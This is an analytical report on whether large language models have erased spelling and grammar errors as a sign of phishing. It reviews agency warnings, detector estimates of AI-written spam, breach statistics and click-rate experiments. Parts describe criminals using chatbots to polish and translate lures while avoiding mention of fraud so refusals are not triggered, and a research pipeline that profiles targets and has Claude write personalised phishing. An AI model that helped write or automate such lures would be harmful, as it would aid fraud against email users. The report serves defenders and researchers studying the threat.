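# Generative AI and the loss of language errors as a warning sign of phishing

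## The claim, and how language errors gave phishing away

Phishing is fraud in which a criminal poses as a trusted sender, such as a bank or an employer, in a message meant to get the reader to click a link, give up a password or send money. The lure is the text of the message, as distinct from its link, attachment or sender address. In generic phishing, the criminal sends the same lure to many people. In spear phishing, the criminal writes the lure for one person, using facts about them, such as their manager's name or a recent purchase.

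Email users have long been told to look for bad spelling and grammar as signs of phishing. The reasoning is that a real bank checks its letters for mistakes, which a fraudster working in a second language often cannot do. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluent prose, and since 2023 police and security agencies have warned that criminals can use them to remove the mistakes. How much this matters depends on whether mistakes were giving phishing away, whether criminals use LLMs to remove them, and whether readers and email filters then catch fewer phishing emails. A phishing email can also be fluent without being tailored to its recipient, though public warnings often conflate the two.

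### The claim as officials made it

In January 2024 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that deals with computer security, wrote in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that generative AI could already produce lures "without the translation, spelling and grammatical mistakes that often reveal phishing". This is an intelligence judgement, a view of what is likely that NCSC analysts form from classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. They publish such judgements without most of the supporting material. The document contains no experiment or count of phishing emails, and no evidence that such mistakes "often" reveal phishing.

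The analysts stated as fact that AI can already write clean lures. They attached a probability only to the forecast, calling it "highly likely" that this would increase over the next two years as models improved and more people used them. The phrase has a fixed meaning in British intelligence writing. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), a government guide, defines "highly likely" as about 80 to 90% and "almost certain" as 95% or more. According to the guide, analysts prefer words to exact percentages because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data. They also separately rate how sound the basis of a judgement is, as high, moderate or low. The NCSC printed no such rating beside its sentence on mistakes, so readers cannot tell how sound the analysts thought its basis was.

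The assessment also graded how much AI would help three groups of attackers, on a scale from minimal to significant "uplift". For social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or information), the NCSC expected some uplift for highly capable states and for organised crime. It expected significant uplift only for the least skilled group (hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists), though "from low base". That pattern fits a claim about language, because lone fraudsters often could not pay somebody who writes good English, as state agencies always could. The NCSC graded research on targets separately and expected smaller gains there, which matters because personalisation depends on such research.

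Elsewhere in the same document, the NCSC went much further, writing that in the period to 2025 LLMs would make it difficult for everyone, whatever their understanding of security, to tell whether an email is genuine. The loss of spelling mistakes would not by itself make it so difficult, since readers can still ask who sent an email and whether its request makes sense. Lindy Cameron, then the agency's chief executive, was more measured in the accompanying news release, calling the use of AI in cyber attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary".

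The NCSC's follow-up report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, kept the general view that AI would improve existing techniques rather than create new kinds of attack. The NCSC still expected AI to help novices from a low base, but now thought the most significant development would be AI that helps attackers find and exploit flaws in software. The report mentions social engineering once, in a list of things attackers almost certainly already use AI for, and does not mention language errors. The NCSC did not withdraw the 2024 claim or report any test of it.

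Other agencies have made the same point. Europol, the European Union's police agency, made it in *ChatGPT*, a March 2023 report based on workshops in which experts tried out the chatbot, according to eucrim's *The Impact of ChatGPT on Law Enforcement*. In a passage quoted in Tech Wire Asia's *Europol*, the agency wrote that targets of mass campaigns could often recognise a fake by obvious language mistakes or by vague and inaccurate content. The FBI told the American public in *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) that AI tools can correct human errors that might otherwise be warning signs of fraud, and that foreign criminals use the tools for translation. It gave no figures for how often this happens.

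### Whether readers used errors, and whether it helped

The advice to look for mistakes was widespread. In *F for Fake* (2011), Blythe, Petrie and Clark noted that guides to spotting phishing often listed poor spelling and grammar among the warning signs. The NCSC's public guidance, cited by McAlaney and Hills (2020) in *Understanding Phishing Email Processing and Perceived Trustworthiness Through Eye Tracking*, also told people to look for misspellings, along with urgency and threatening language.

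People absorbed this advice. In a survey of 224 people by Blythe and colleagues, respondents generally agreed that they would be suspicious of an official email with spelling or grammatical mistakes. The belief persisted after ChatGPT's release. In *Oh, sh*t! I actually opened the document!* (2024), a study of people who encountered suspicious emails while wearing virtual reality headsets, participants found mistakes in the text about as helpful as logical clues such as an improbable request. One participant said they "don't think the hackers have good grammar".

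What people say they look for can differ from what changes their judgement, so experiments that vary only the errors are more useful here than surveys. The cleanest such experiment was not about phishing. In *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties*, Witchel, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked 100 adults in the UK to rate short posts about multiple sclerosis, written in the style of a health forum. Each of the nine posts had three versions, with zero, two or five obvious misspellings, such as "pisitive" and "esstimate". Each participant read one version of every post and marked how far they trusted it on an unnumbered slider, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100.

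Two errors lowered trust in a post by 5.9 points, and five errors lowered it by about 13.5. Trust therefore fell almost in proportion to the number of errors, by a little under three points each, rather than all at once at the first typo. Differences in content accounted for the gap of 28.6 points between the most and least trusted posts, so five misspellings had nearly half the effect of the largest difference in content. The penalty may well be larger in a phishing email, because readers expect typing mistakes from patients on a forum but not from a bank.

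McAlaney and Hills tested emails directly, on a much smaller scale, by showing 22 psychology students 32 emails for ten seconds each while a camera tracked their eyes. The emails came in matched versions, with and without one of four warning signs: a misspelling, a threat, urgency or a mention of financial information. Only the misspelling made a statistically significant difference to how trustworthy the students rated the email. On average, the students took nearly five seconds to look at the misspelling, compared with about a second and a half for threats and urgency. A person clearing an inbox may not spend five seconds on a message.

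The result calls for caution for two reasons besides the sample size. McAlaney and Hills describe the misspellings as being in the sender's address, which would be a different warning sign from a mistake in the message. They also report that the students trusted emails with warning signs less, but their published averages are higher for those emails (5.27) than for emails without warning signs (4.83), on a scale whose upper end they label "highly trustworthy". Either they reversed the scale at some point or the direction of the effect is in doubt.

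In both experiments, the researchers had planted the errors in the emails or posts. Real phishing had fewer errors than the advice implied, even before LLMs. Blythe and colleagues went through all 100 scams that the public archive MillerSmiles had stored over a few days in October 2009. Most posed as messages from banks.

| Obvious language errors in the lure | Share of 100 phishing emails, October 2009 |
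|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| One or two | 50% |
| Three or more | 11% |

About one in nine emails in the archive, then, had the garbled English that people remember. Many of the clean emails contained text copied from genuine advertising for banking or security services, so criminals had a way round their own bad English more than a decade before ChatGPT. The archive may overstate how common errors were, because it holds scams that people recognised and reported. It also consists largely of generic phishing, so the count is weak evidence of how well criminals wrote when they targeted one person.

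Half of the lures had one or two mistakes, and in the Witchel experiment two mistakes lowered a forum post's score by about six points out of 100. This suggests that mistakes in lures have a modest effect. They might put off a reader who was already doubtful, but they seem unlikely to stop an unsuspecting one.

The survey by Blythe and colleagues points the same way. Respondents judged ten phishing emails and ten genuine mass mailings, first from the subject line alone and then with the text. On average, they firmly identified 3.5 of the ten phishing emails from the subject line and 7.2 with the text, so something in the body of the message helped. Yet respondents who said they were more suspicious of bad spelling and grammar were no better at telling the two kinds apart. Wariness of unknown senders and the habit of updating software predicted accuracy, but together they explained only about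 4% of the differences between people. The result for spelling and grammar is weaker evidence against the warning sign than it looks, because the sample was highly educated, nearly everyone may have been alert to mistakes already, and the researchers did not vary the number of errors.

A smaller study in the same paper suggests that people fell for phishing partly because they missed the errors. Blythe and colleagues interviewed eight blind people, all skilled computer users, and gave them ten phishing emails to examine. None of the emails fooled them. Their screen readers, which speak text aloud, garbled misspellings that a sighted person might skim past. "I've never thought of my screen reader as a security device before," one said. In the larger survey, however, the 32 blind or partially sighted respondents did no better than the rest, so the interviewees may have done well because they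 were reading carefully in an interview about phishing.

Readers have always had warning signs other than language errors. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), another eye-tracking study, participants paid attention to the sender's address in 64% of the cases where they did not fall for a phishing email, compared with 36% of the cases where they did. For three of the phishing emails, participants' most common reason for distrust was a suspicious address. Some participants noticed a suspicious sign but trusted the message anyway.

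Language errors did offer a warning sign that carried over from one scam to the next. Blythe and colleagues cite interviews in which Downs and colleagues found that people who were not computer experts coped well with familiar risks but did not extend their caution to unfamiliar ones. Someone who has learned to distrust emails about lottery wins may still believe one about a parcel, but a misspelled word looks wrong in both.

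### What a warning sign is worth

How strongly a language error should make a reader suspect phishing depends on how often phishing emails contain one and how often legitimate emails do. Blythe and colleagues measured only the first rate, so all the figures in the example below are invented.

Suppose that 1% of the emails reaching an inbox are phishing, and that 40% of phishing emails and 5% of legitimate ones contain a language error. Errors are then eight times as common in phishing emails, so finding one raises the odds of phishing from 1:99 to 8:99, a probability of about 7.5%. The other 60% of phishing emails and 95% of legitimate ones have no errors, so finding none multiplies the original odds by 0.63 and lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.6%.

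Now suppose that criminals start using LLMs and the share of phishing with errors drops to 5%, the same as in legitimate mail. In an inbox of 10,000 emails, the two situations look like this:

| Invented figures | Phishing emails | Legitimate emails | Chance that such an email is phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: contains an error | 40 | 495 | 7.5% |
| Before: clean | 60 | 9,405 | 0.6% |
| After: contains an error | 5 | 495 | 1% |
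| After: clean | 95 | 9,405 | 1% |

Readers can no longer treat language errors as a sign of phishing or clean text as a sign of safety. The second loss is easier to overlook, because a reader who keeps the old habit will still treat a well-written email as a 0.6% risk when the risk has risen to 1%.

Even before the change, language errors were a poor sign to use alone. Of the 535 emails with an error, 495 were legitimate, so deleting them all would have lost about twelve good messages for every phishing email caught, while still letting 60 phishing emails through. Errors were more useful to a reader who already had doubts. If the reader thinks an unexpected request for a password has a 20% chance of being phishing, then at the same invented rates an error raises that chance to 67% and clean text lowers it to about 14%. After the change, the chance stays at 20% with or without an error, and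 the reader has to decide by some other means.

Personalisation reduces suspicion separately from the quality of the prose. A lure that mentions the reader's real manager or a real invoice looks expected, so the reader starts out less suspicious. An LLM could help a criminal both personalise a message and remove its language errors, but an experiment that changes both at once cannot show which change fooled people.

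If LLMs pushed the error rate in phishing below the rate in ordinary mail, a typo would be mild evidence that an email was legitimate, contrary to the old advice. For example, if errors appeared in only 1% of phishing but still in 5% of legitimate mail, an email with a typo would have a 0.2% chance of being phishing.

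## How language models remove the errors, and how much real phishing they write

Fraudsters with weak English had some help before LLMs. A spell-checker catches "pisitive" but often misses a correctly spelled word in the wrong place, and it cannot suggest how a bank would phrase a request. Older translation software often produced understandable sentences that no native speaker would write. Copying a genuine bank email, as many phishers in the 2009 archive did, worked only when a suitable original existed.

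LLMs produce normal spelling and idiom by default because they are trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it by fluent writers. A sender can type notes in Russian and get back a polite English payment reminder, paste in a clumsy draft for correction, or turn one message into dozens of differently worded versions. Each request takes seconds and costs a fraction of a cent. None of this requires facts about the recipient, so it helps with generic phishing as much as with spear phishing.

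AI companies train their models to refuse to help with fraud, but a scammer can ask a model to correct a text without mentioning fraud. The same reminder about an unpaid invoice can be honest or a phishing lure, depending on whether the recipient owes the money. *The email Turing Test* (2024), a blog post by the email security company Barracuda, calls LLMs a "godsend" for honest people writing in a second language. If a model refused to correct payment reminders, most of the people affected would be these honest writers.

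Providers can learn more from what an account does over time. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group that used Google's Gemini to look for particular people's email addresses and soon afterwards sent phishing to those addresses. Google then disabled the group's accounts. Criminals can also run freely downloadable models on their own computers, where no provider sees the requests.

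### How much malicious email LLMs write

The NCSC forecast in 2024 that this use would grow, but gave no count. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda, provided one in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*. They studied hundreds of thousands of spam and business email compromise (BEC) emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Spam is unsolicited bulk mail and includes advertising as well as fraud. In BEC, the sender poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment.

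Nobody can tell for certain whether a person or an LLM wrote a particular email. The researchers therefore used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a dividing line. People almost certainly wrote the earlier emails, so the share of them that a detector flags as LLM-written gives its false-positive rate. The researchers also tested the detectors on emails they had generated with LLMs. All three detectors showed a steady rise in LLM-written email after ChatGPT's release.

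Because detectors make errors, the share of emails they flag can differ from the share that LLMs wrote. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written emails and catches 80% of LLM-written ones. If it flags 41% of a batch, then LLMs wrote (41 − 1) / (80 − 1), or about 51%, of the emails. A detector that rarely flags human writing but misses some LLM writing therefore tends to underestimate the LLM-written share. Hao and colleagues used their most precise detector and presented the results as minimums. They estimated that in April 2025, LLMs wrote at least about 51% of the spam and 14% of the BEC emails.

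The figure for BEC may be lower because these emails go to selected people, so the sender has less need to produce text in bulk. It may also be lower because many of the emails are only a sentence or two long, which leaves little room for language errors and little text for a detector to analyze.

*Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (Barracuda, 2025) found that LLM-written emails were typically more formal than human-written ones, with fewer grammatical errors and more sophisticated language, but conveyed no more urgency. Some were reworded versions of the same message, which Barracuda likens to A/B testing, where marketers send out several versions to see which works best. The rewording alone doesn't prove that criminals compared results, since they may only have wanted to get past filters that look for identical copies. Hao, quoted in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails,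 Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025), concluded that attackers were mainly using AI to reduce mistakes and had not changed their strategies.

This is the most direct evidence that LLMs are removing errors from real malicious email, but it is partly circular. Detectors flag emails that resemble LLM prose, which is usually formal and correct, so flagged emails will tend to be formal and correct whoever wrote them. Counting errors in all malicious email, year by year, would avoid this problem.

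The data also come from one company's customers, mostly in countries where English is widely spoken, and cover only emails that Barracuda caught. If LLM-written emails get past its filters more often than other emails, the true shares are higher. The 51% figure is a share of all spam, which includes unwanted advertisements as well as phishing. Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, said in Columbia Magazine's *The Deepfake Scam Era Is Upon Us. Here’s How to Get Ready* (2026) that the polished English likely helped criminals evade filters and fool more people. Both effects are plausible, but data on caught emails cannot confirm them.

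DomainTools (2025), summarising that year's edition of Verizon's annual study of data breaches, also reported that the use of AI-generated text in malicious emails had doubled in two years. The doubling alone does not show how common such text is, since the share could have risen from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. Security companies benefit from alarming numbers, so their counts deserve little weight without a published error rate.

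Even for a single campaign, it is hard to tell how much of the content AI wrote. In August 2026, according to Microsoft (2026), a fraudster posing as company executives sent more than a million emails over three days, asking accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000. A fake invoice and an invented exchange between two executives appeared below each request. The emails' code had long explanatory comments and neatly labelled sections, which are common in AI output, but Microsoft cautioned that such signs do not establish how much of the content AI generated.

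The emails still had visible faults. In the invented exchange, the chief executive asked for the invoice to go straight to the accounts department without a copy to him, yet the invoice arrived from his own address. Microsoft also quotes the subject-line phrase "ACH Parment", apparently a misspelling of "payment" (ACH is an American bank transfer system), so using AI may not have removed every error. Personalisation was limited too. The names of the company and its executive changed between targets while the story stayed largely the same, which ordinary mail-merge software can do.

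### Languages other than English

LLMs may make more difference in languages that few foreigners write well, such as Finnish, Estonian or Japanese. Foreign criminals phishing in these languages had to rely on poor translation or find a fluent accomplice, so language errors were probably a better warning sign there than in English.

In the invented inbox from the previous section, 1% of emails are phishing and 5% of legitimate emails contain an error. Suppose now that 90% of phishing emails contain one, instead of 40%. An email without errors then has about a 0.1% chance of being phishing. If LLMs bring the error rate in phishing down to 5%, that chance rises tenfold, to 1%, compared with a rise from 0.6% to 1% in the English example. Criminals who had avoided the language altogether might also start using it, which would increase the amount of phishing.

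*How Criminals Are Using Generative AI* (Schneier, 2024) quotes a report that calls translation one of the technology's most disruptive features for criminals, because it opened markets that language barriers had closed to some groups. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that APT42, a hacking group backed by the Iranian government, used Gemini to translate into and out of local languages and to understand unfamiliar phrases.

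Verizon's 2026 study of breaches includes an analysis of 793 malicious users of Anthropic's Claude. Attackers used AI for familiar techniques, including writing phishing emails in the target's language, according to *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, a security professional's summary (jcmunera, 2026). In its own, slightly larger analysis, Anthropic (2026) explains that it chose accounts with enough detail to classify their methods, so the sample cannot show how common the practice is. This is evidence that attackers use AI for phishing, but how much the quality of phishing in smaller languages has improved is much less certain.

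### Scammers who may have preferred implausible messages

Some scammers may not have wanted a more convincing message. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley considered frauds in which the first email starts a long correspondence. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but answering replies takes work, which is wasted on anyone who becomes suspicious before paying. An absurd story about a Nigerian fortune puts off sceptical people at the start, so those who reply are unusually likely to pay.

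In simplified form, the scammer's profit is what victims pay minus the cost of handling all replies. The table compares two messages, each sent to the same number of people, when a reply costs $30 to handle and when it costs 50 cents.

| Invented figures | Replies | Victims who pay $2,000 | Profit at $30 per reply | Profit at $0.50 per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible message | 1,000 | 10 | −$10,000 | $19,500 |
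| Implausible message | 100 | 8 | $13,000 | $15,950 |

If each reply costs $30 to handle, the plausible message wins two more victims but loses money, because the scammer also has to deal with 990 people who never pay. At 50 cents per reply, it is the better choice. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, and Barath Raghavan, a computer scientist, made essentially this counterargument in a 2023 essay for *Wired*. They argued that the labour of persuading people after the first contact had limited these scams, and that LLMs could hold the conversations cheaply and in large numbers.

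Criminals have begun to use LLMs in such conversations. Yisroel Mirsky of Ben-Gurion University and his colleagues drew on 145 interviews, conducted between 2022 and 2026, with insiders of crime syndicates in Southeast Asia, and found that AI chat tools had become routine. People still do much of the work, however. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes criminals in the same region forcing trafficking victims to run investment scams. The cost of a reply has probably fallen, but it is not close to zero everywhere.

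Herley's argument fits advance-fee fraud (in which the victim pays a fee on the promise of a larger sum), and to some extent romance and investment scams. It does not fit phishing for passwords, where a fake login page handles every visitor automatically and a sceptical visitor does the criminal little harm unless they report the page. It also does not fit BEC, which depends on an employee believing the request is real. Herley was also writing about implausible stories. Popular retellings extend his argument to bad spelling, but his economic model is not evidence that scammers misspelled words on purpose. The phishers of 2009 who copied genuine bank text were plainly trying to look real.

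### What loss and breach statistics can show

If fluent lures fool more people, losses and break-ins might rise. The FBI's figures come from victims' accounts in complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). For 2025, the FBI also counted the complaints that contained AI-related information.

| Complaints to the FBI, 2025 | All | AI-related | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing: complaints | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |
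| Phishing and spoofing: losses | $216 million | $10 million | 4.8% |
| BEC: complaints | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| BEC: losses | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |

The AI-related share of BEC complaints is far below the 14% of BEC emails that Hao and colleagues attributed to LLMs, but the two figures measure different things. A victim may notice an odd cloned voice on the telephone, but cannot tell whether a person or an LLM wrote a well-written email. AI-related losses made up $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams, and the FBI concludes that many of these victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is likely, but the remaining losses could also come from scams that used no AI.

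Trends in complaints are also hard to interpret. Phishing complaints to the FBI from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. Better writing is unlikely to explain a rise of that size, because ChatGPT was available throughout those years. Changes in how people report fraud or how the FBI classifies it could have contributed.

In Verizon's 2026 study of breaches at organisations, as jcmunera summarises it, 16% of breaches began with phishing, about the same as the year before, while the share that began with software flaws rose from 20% to 31%. In the intrusions covered by Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the share that began with email phishing fell to 6% in 2025, which Google Cloud attributes to better automated defences.

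These figures count against the idea that fluently written phishing emails have made email phishing a much more common way into companies. They do not rule out a smaller effect, because better filters could have offset it. Phishing's share of break-ins can also stay flat or fall while the number of phishing break-ins grows, if other kinds grow faster. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) says on its web page that people have "gotten better at spotting phishing emails". The figure beside that remark, a click rate 40% higher on mobile devices, compares two channels and does not show that people have improved at judging email.

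The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted 88% more business email compromise (BEC) attacks seeking wire transfers in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first (*Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026*, 2026). The average attempt was for $61,732. LLMs had already been writing fluent English for more than three years, so their fluency alone is unlikely to explain a jump within three months.

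## Whether people are fooled more often

Experiments can test the effect of better writing more directly than crime statistics can. Researchers send people harmless phishing emails and measure the click rate, the share of recipients who click the link. Not everyone who clicks would be defrauded, since some people notice the fraud before they type a password. But the text of an email mostly affects whether the reader clicks, so the click rate is a reasonable measure of how persuasive the email is.

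The simplest test of the claim about language errors would be to send two versions of the same email, one with mistakes and one without. The best-known experiments on LLM phishing instead compared whole emails, which could differ in topic, apparent sender and personalisation as well as in language.

### Small experiments with recruited volunteers

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which 112 people recruited around a university each received one of four emails about Starbucks. A real phishing email from an online collection had a click rate of 19–28%, and one written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had 30–44%. Emails the researchers wrote by hand using a method called the V-Triad had 69–79%, and those made by combining GPT-4 with the V-Triad had 43–81%.

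Each group had only about 28 people, so three more clicks would raise its click rate by over ten points. GPT-4's lead over the real phishing email is therefore uncertain. The expert emails had a larger lead over GPT-4's, and poor English probably doesn't explain it, since GPT-4 wrote fluently. The V-Triad covers more than twenty features of a message, and obvious spelling errors are only one of them.

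Some of the same researchers then ran the experiment that most public discussion relies on. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026; preprint 2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues randomly divided 101 university recruits into four groups. The counts below are calculated from the published click rates.

| Group | Source of the text | Fit to the recipient | Clicked |
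|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Real spam, reworked | Slight: a paid workshop for researchers | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Human experts | The researchers | Partial: a research project meant to suit any academic | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Automated AI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Close: based on a profile of the person | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| AI with human edits | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checked by the researchers | Close: based on a profile of the person | 14 of 25 (56%) |

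For the two AI groups, a program searched the web for each person's work and interests and compiled a profile, which Claude used to write an email. The profiles were accurate and sufficient in 88% of cases. The search was easier because recruits had stated their university and field when they signed up.

The difference between 12% and 54% is too large to be chance, even in groups this small, but it does not measure the effect of fluent language. The control email offered something different from the AI emails and was barely personalised. The researchers had not picked it for its language errors, and they had reworded it until email programs stopped blocking it. The effect of any mistakes it contained cannot be separated from the effect of an unappealing offer.

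People wrote the expert email, and everyone in the group received essentially the same text, yet it also reached 54%. A well-chosen offer from a plausible sender was therefore enough to produce the whole gap, without an LLM or detailed research on each recipient. Heiding and colleagues caution that a single email like this would work less well on a group more varied than university researchers and students.

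Human editing provided a small test of whether extra polish raises the click rate. The researchers edited the text of 48% of the emails in the last group, mostly by replacing a word or a few words, and the click rate was almost the same as without edits. But groups of about 25 are too small to show that two methods work equally well. The true click rates for the expert and automated emails could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction.

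The rates themselves are probably far above those of real phishing. The researchers had offered recruits a $5 gift card or donation and told them to expect targeted marketing emails, so recruits had less reason to be suspicious when one arrived.

Afterwards, participants explained in their own words why they had or had not clicked. About 40% of those in the AI groups said that personalisation had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group. Participants in the AI and expert groups trusted the email's presentation, which included spelling, grammar and layout, equally often. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender, because the researchers had to use an unfamiliar web domain. These answers suggest that personalisation mattered more than presentation, but they are only self-reports, and the researchers categorised them jointly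 without checking whether independent readers would agree.

The closest thing to a test of visible mistakes happened by accident. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, a formatting fault turned everything after the start of the link into one long hyperlink. Eight of those 11 people clicked, compared with five of the 13 who received the email as intended. Only one person mentioned the fault. The difference could easily be due to chance, and a formatting fault is not a spelling mistake, but there was no sign that an obvious flaw put readers off. Heiding and colleagues called for proper experiments with typos.

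### What automation saves

The same experiment gives a better idea of what LLMs change for criminals. Researching and writing a personalised email by hand took about 34 minutes, based on four targets. Checking and correcting the AI's work took under three minutes, or 92% less time. Fully automated emails cost about four cents each.

Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. They calculated the expected income from an email by multiplying the click rate, the chance that a click leads to a payment, and the size of the payment. With a 54% click rate, a 2.35% chance of payment and $136 per victim, an email earns about $1.70 whether an expert or an AI wrote it. AI is more profitable in their model because they assumed that an AI email takes one minute of work and an expert's takes 30.

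Two of the model's assumptions make the 50-fold figure doubtful. The chance that a click leads to payment comes from ordinary online marketing, because good data on phishing was lacking. The model also counts half an hour of labour for every expert email, although the researchers sent one text to their whole group. A criminal could do the same, and automation would then save much less. A fraudster would also have to build the tool. The researchers estimate that this would take 260 hours, and that an attacker would need between about 2,800 and 46,000 targets to recover the cost, depending on how often clicks lead to payment.

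The time saving is better supported than the profit estimate, and it could increase the number of victims even if AI emails are no more persuasive than expert ones. Criminals who previously had time only for generic phishing could personalise their emails.

### How the 54% figure was misquoted

Heiding and colleagues found no difference between AI and human experts, but others have cited their numbers as evidence of a large one. The security company CrowdStrike compares the 54% for AI with 12% for "human-crafted phishing attempts" on its web page *How adversaries are using GenAI for social engineering attacks*. CrowdStrike credits the figures to an unnamed 2024 study, and they match the Heiding preprint. The law firm Morgan Lewis uses the phrase "human-generated attempts" in its summary, *Key Takeaways from the CrowdStrike Global Threat Report 2025* (2025).

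Microsoft used more careful wording, comparing 54% for AI-automated emails with 12% for "standard attempts" and calling this a 4.5-fold increase. Elsewhere in its *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft (2025) cites the preprint for the 50-fold profit estimate. PC Gamer changed the "standard attempts" back to human ones in its headline, "People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often than human ones". According to the article, Microsoft linked the higher rate to more targeted phishing.

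All these versions leave out the expert group. The 12% figure comes from one reworked spam message, and nobody knows whether a person or an AI wrote the original. When the experiment compared AI with skilled human writers, the rate was 54% for both.

### A test on 7,741 university staff

A much larger experiment separates language from personalisation better, though still imperfectly. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent emails to 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular security training. They compared generic phishing with spear phishing, and human writing with LLM writing.

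| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by an LLM | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Spear phishing, written by an LLM | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Spear phishing, written by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues report the third click rate as 10.0% of all emails sent, or 10.4% of those delivered.

The two generic emails come closest to testing whether LLM prose fools more people. The human-written email's click rate was 0.4 percentage points higher, a difference well within chance. The standard error of the difference, calculated from each email's click rate and the number delivered, is about 0.64 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from a 0.9-point advantage for the LLM email to a 1.6-point advantage for the human-written one.

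The human and LLM emails had different topics, which could be hiding an effect of using an LLM in either direction. The human email told staff to change their password for a file-sharing service, while the LLM email invited them to a survey about communication within the university. Two human-written emails in the university's 2024 training, both about passwords, had click rates of 5.3% among academic staff and 7.0% among other staff. That gap of 1.7 percentage points is four times as large as the one between the human and LLM emails. The new password email also resembled the earlier ones, so some staff may have recognised it, which should have made the LLM email seem more effective by comparison.

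The human-written email also contained no deliberate language errors. The result is evidence against the idea that LLM prose is more persuasive than competent human prose, but it cannot show what happens when an LLM corrects a badly written phishing email, which is what the public warnings describe.

Personalised emails did much better than generic ones, and Czybik and colleagues conclude that LLM spear phishing almost triples the click rate. Part of that difference arose because the two groups of recipients were not alike. Everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, because the program needed it, while about 85% of those who got a generic email had none. To check for bias, the researchers also sent generic emails to some people with public profiles. The next table combines the human and LLM versions of those emails.

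| Public information about the recipient | Generic phishing | LLM spear phishing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 of 3,106 (3.6%) | Not sent |
| Little | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) |
| Moderate | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) |
| Much | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) |

Among people with public profiles, 5.9% clicked on generic phishing and 10.4% on LLM spear phishing. The second rate is not quite double the first, but the difference is still larger than chance would explain. This comparison is fairer than one that includes staff without public profiles, who may click less because they use their email less or receive fewer invitations from strangers.

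The same subgroup also provides evidence about fluency. Among people with profiles, the LLM's generic email had a slightly higher click rate than the human one, with 18 clicks from 264 emails against 14 from 283. Among people without profiles, the human email had the slightly higher rate. Neither difference is statistically significant, and one would expect such a reversal if the two emails were about equally effective.

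Personalising phishing emails hardly helped when the targets had the most information online. Czybik and colleagues found that the LLM reused fewer details from long profiles and matched the person's actual interests less closely. These recipients may also have been harder to fool, since a professor with a long web page probably gets many unwanted conference invitations and has learned to ignore them.

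The personalised emails also differed in topic and sender. The program matched each recipient with a suitable invented sender, and most of the emails were about conferences, seminars or collaborations. Nobody received an unpersonalised conference invitation, so some of the gain could come from the topic or sender. This matters for criminals too, because choosing a better topic takes less work than researching thousands of people.

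More people clicked on the personalised emails than on the generic one, even though GPT-4o, a large commercial model, wrote the generic email and much smaller models, which the researchers could run on their own hardware, wrote the personalised ones. This suggests that fluency doesn't explain the extra clicks. Newer models might well do better at both the research and the writing. In a small trial, ChatGPT built better profiles than the local models did.

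A senior researcher who wrote spear phishing emails by hand did better still, with a click rate of 24.2%. The researcher spent five minutes reading about each of 100 people and two minutes writing to them, with the same choice of senders as the program. The rate is based on only 99 delivered emails, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 34%, but even the low end is well above the LLM's 10.4%. Both sets of emails were personalised, so the researcher probably gained more from judging what would interest each person than from better grammar. But the researcher needed nearly 12 hours for 100 people, while the program took about 45 seconds and cost about three cents for each.

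The absolute rates may be lower than in an ordinary week because the university had announced the training beforehand and told staff to delete suspicious emails. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Baillon and colleagues in which people clicked more without a warning. The warning might also have affected the comparison if it made staff watch for familiar password scams more than for invitations in their own field. The university had set its spam filter to let the emails through, so the rates apply only to emails that reach an inbox.

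### Other workplaces, and the missing experiment

Other large experiments have compared LLM and human emails without personalising them. Czybik and colleagues' review of earlier work describes one by Weinz and colleagues (2025), with 36,699 participants in organisations of different sizes. In some cases, particularly in smaller companies, more than 30% of recipients clicked on LLM-written emails, and the LLM emails sometimes did better than traditional phishing. Bethany and colleagues (2025) tested 9,129 people at a university with lateral phishing, in which the email appears to come from inside the organisation, and found that LLM emails could match human ones.

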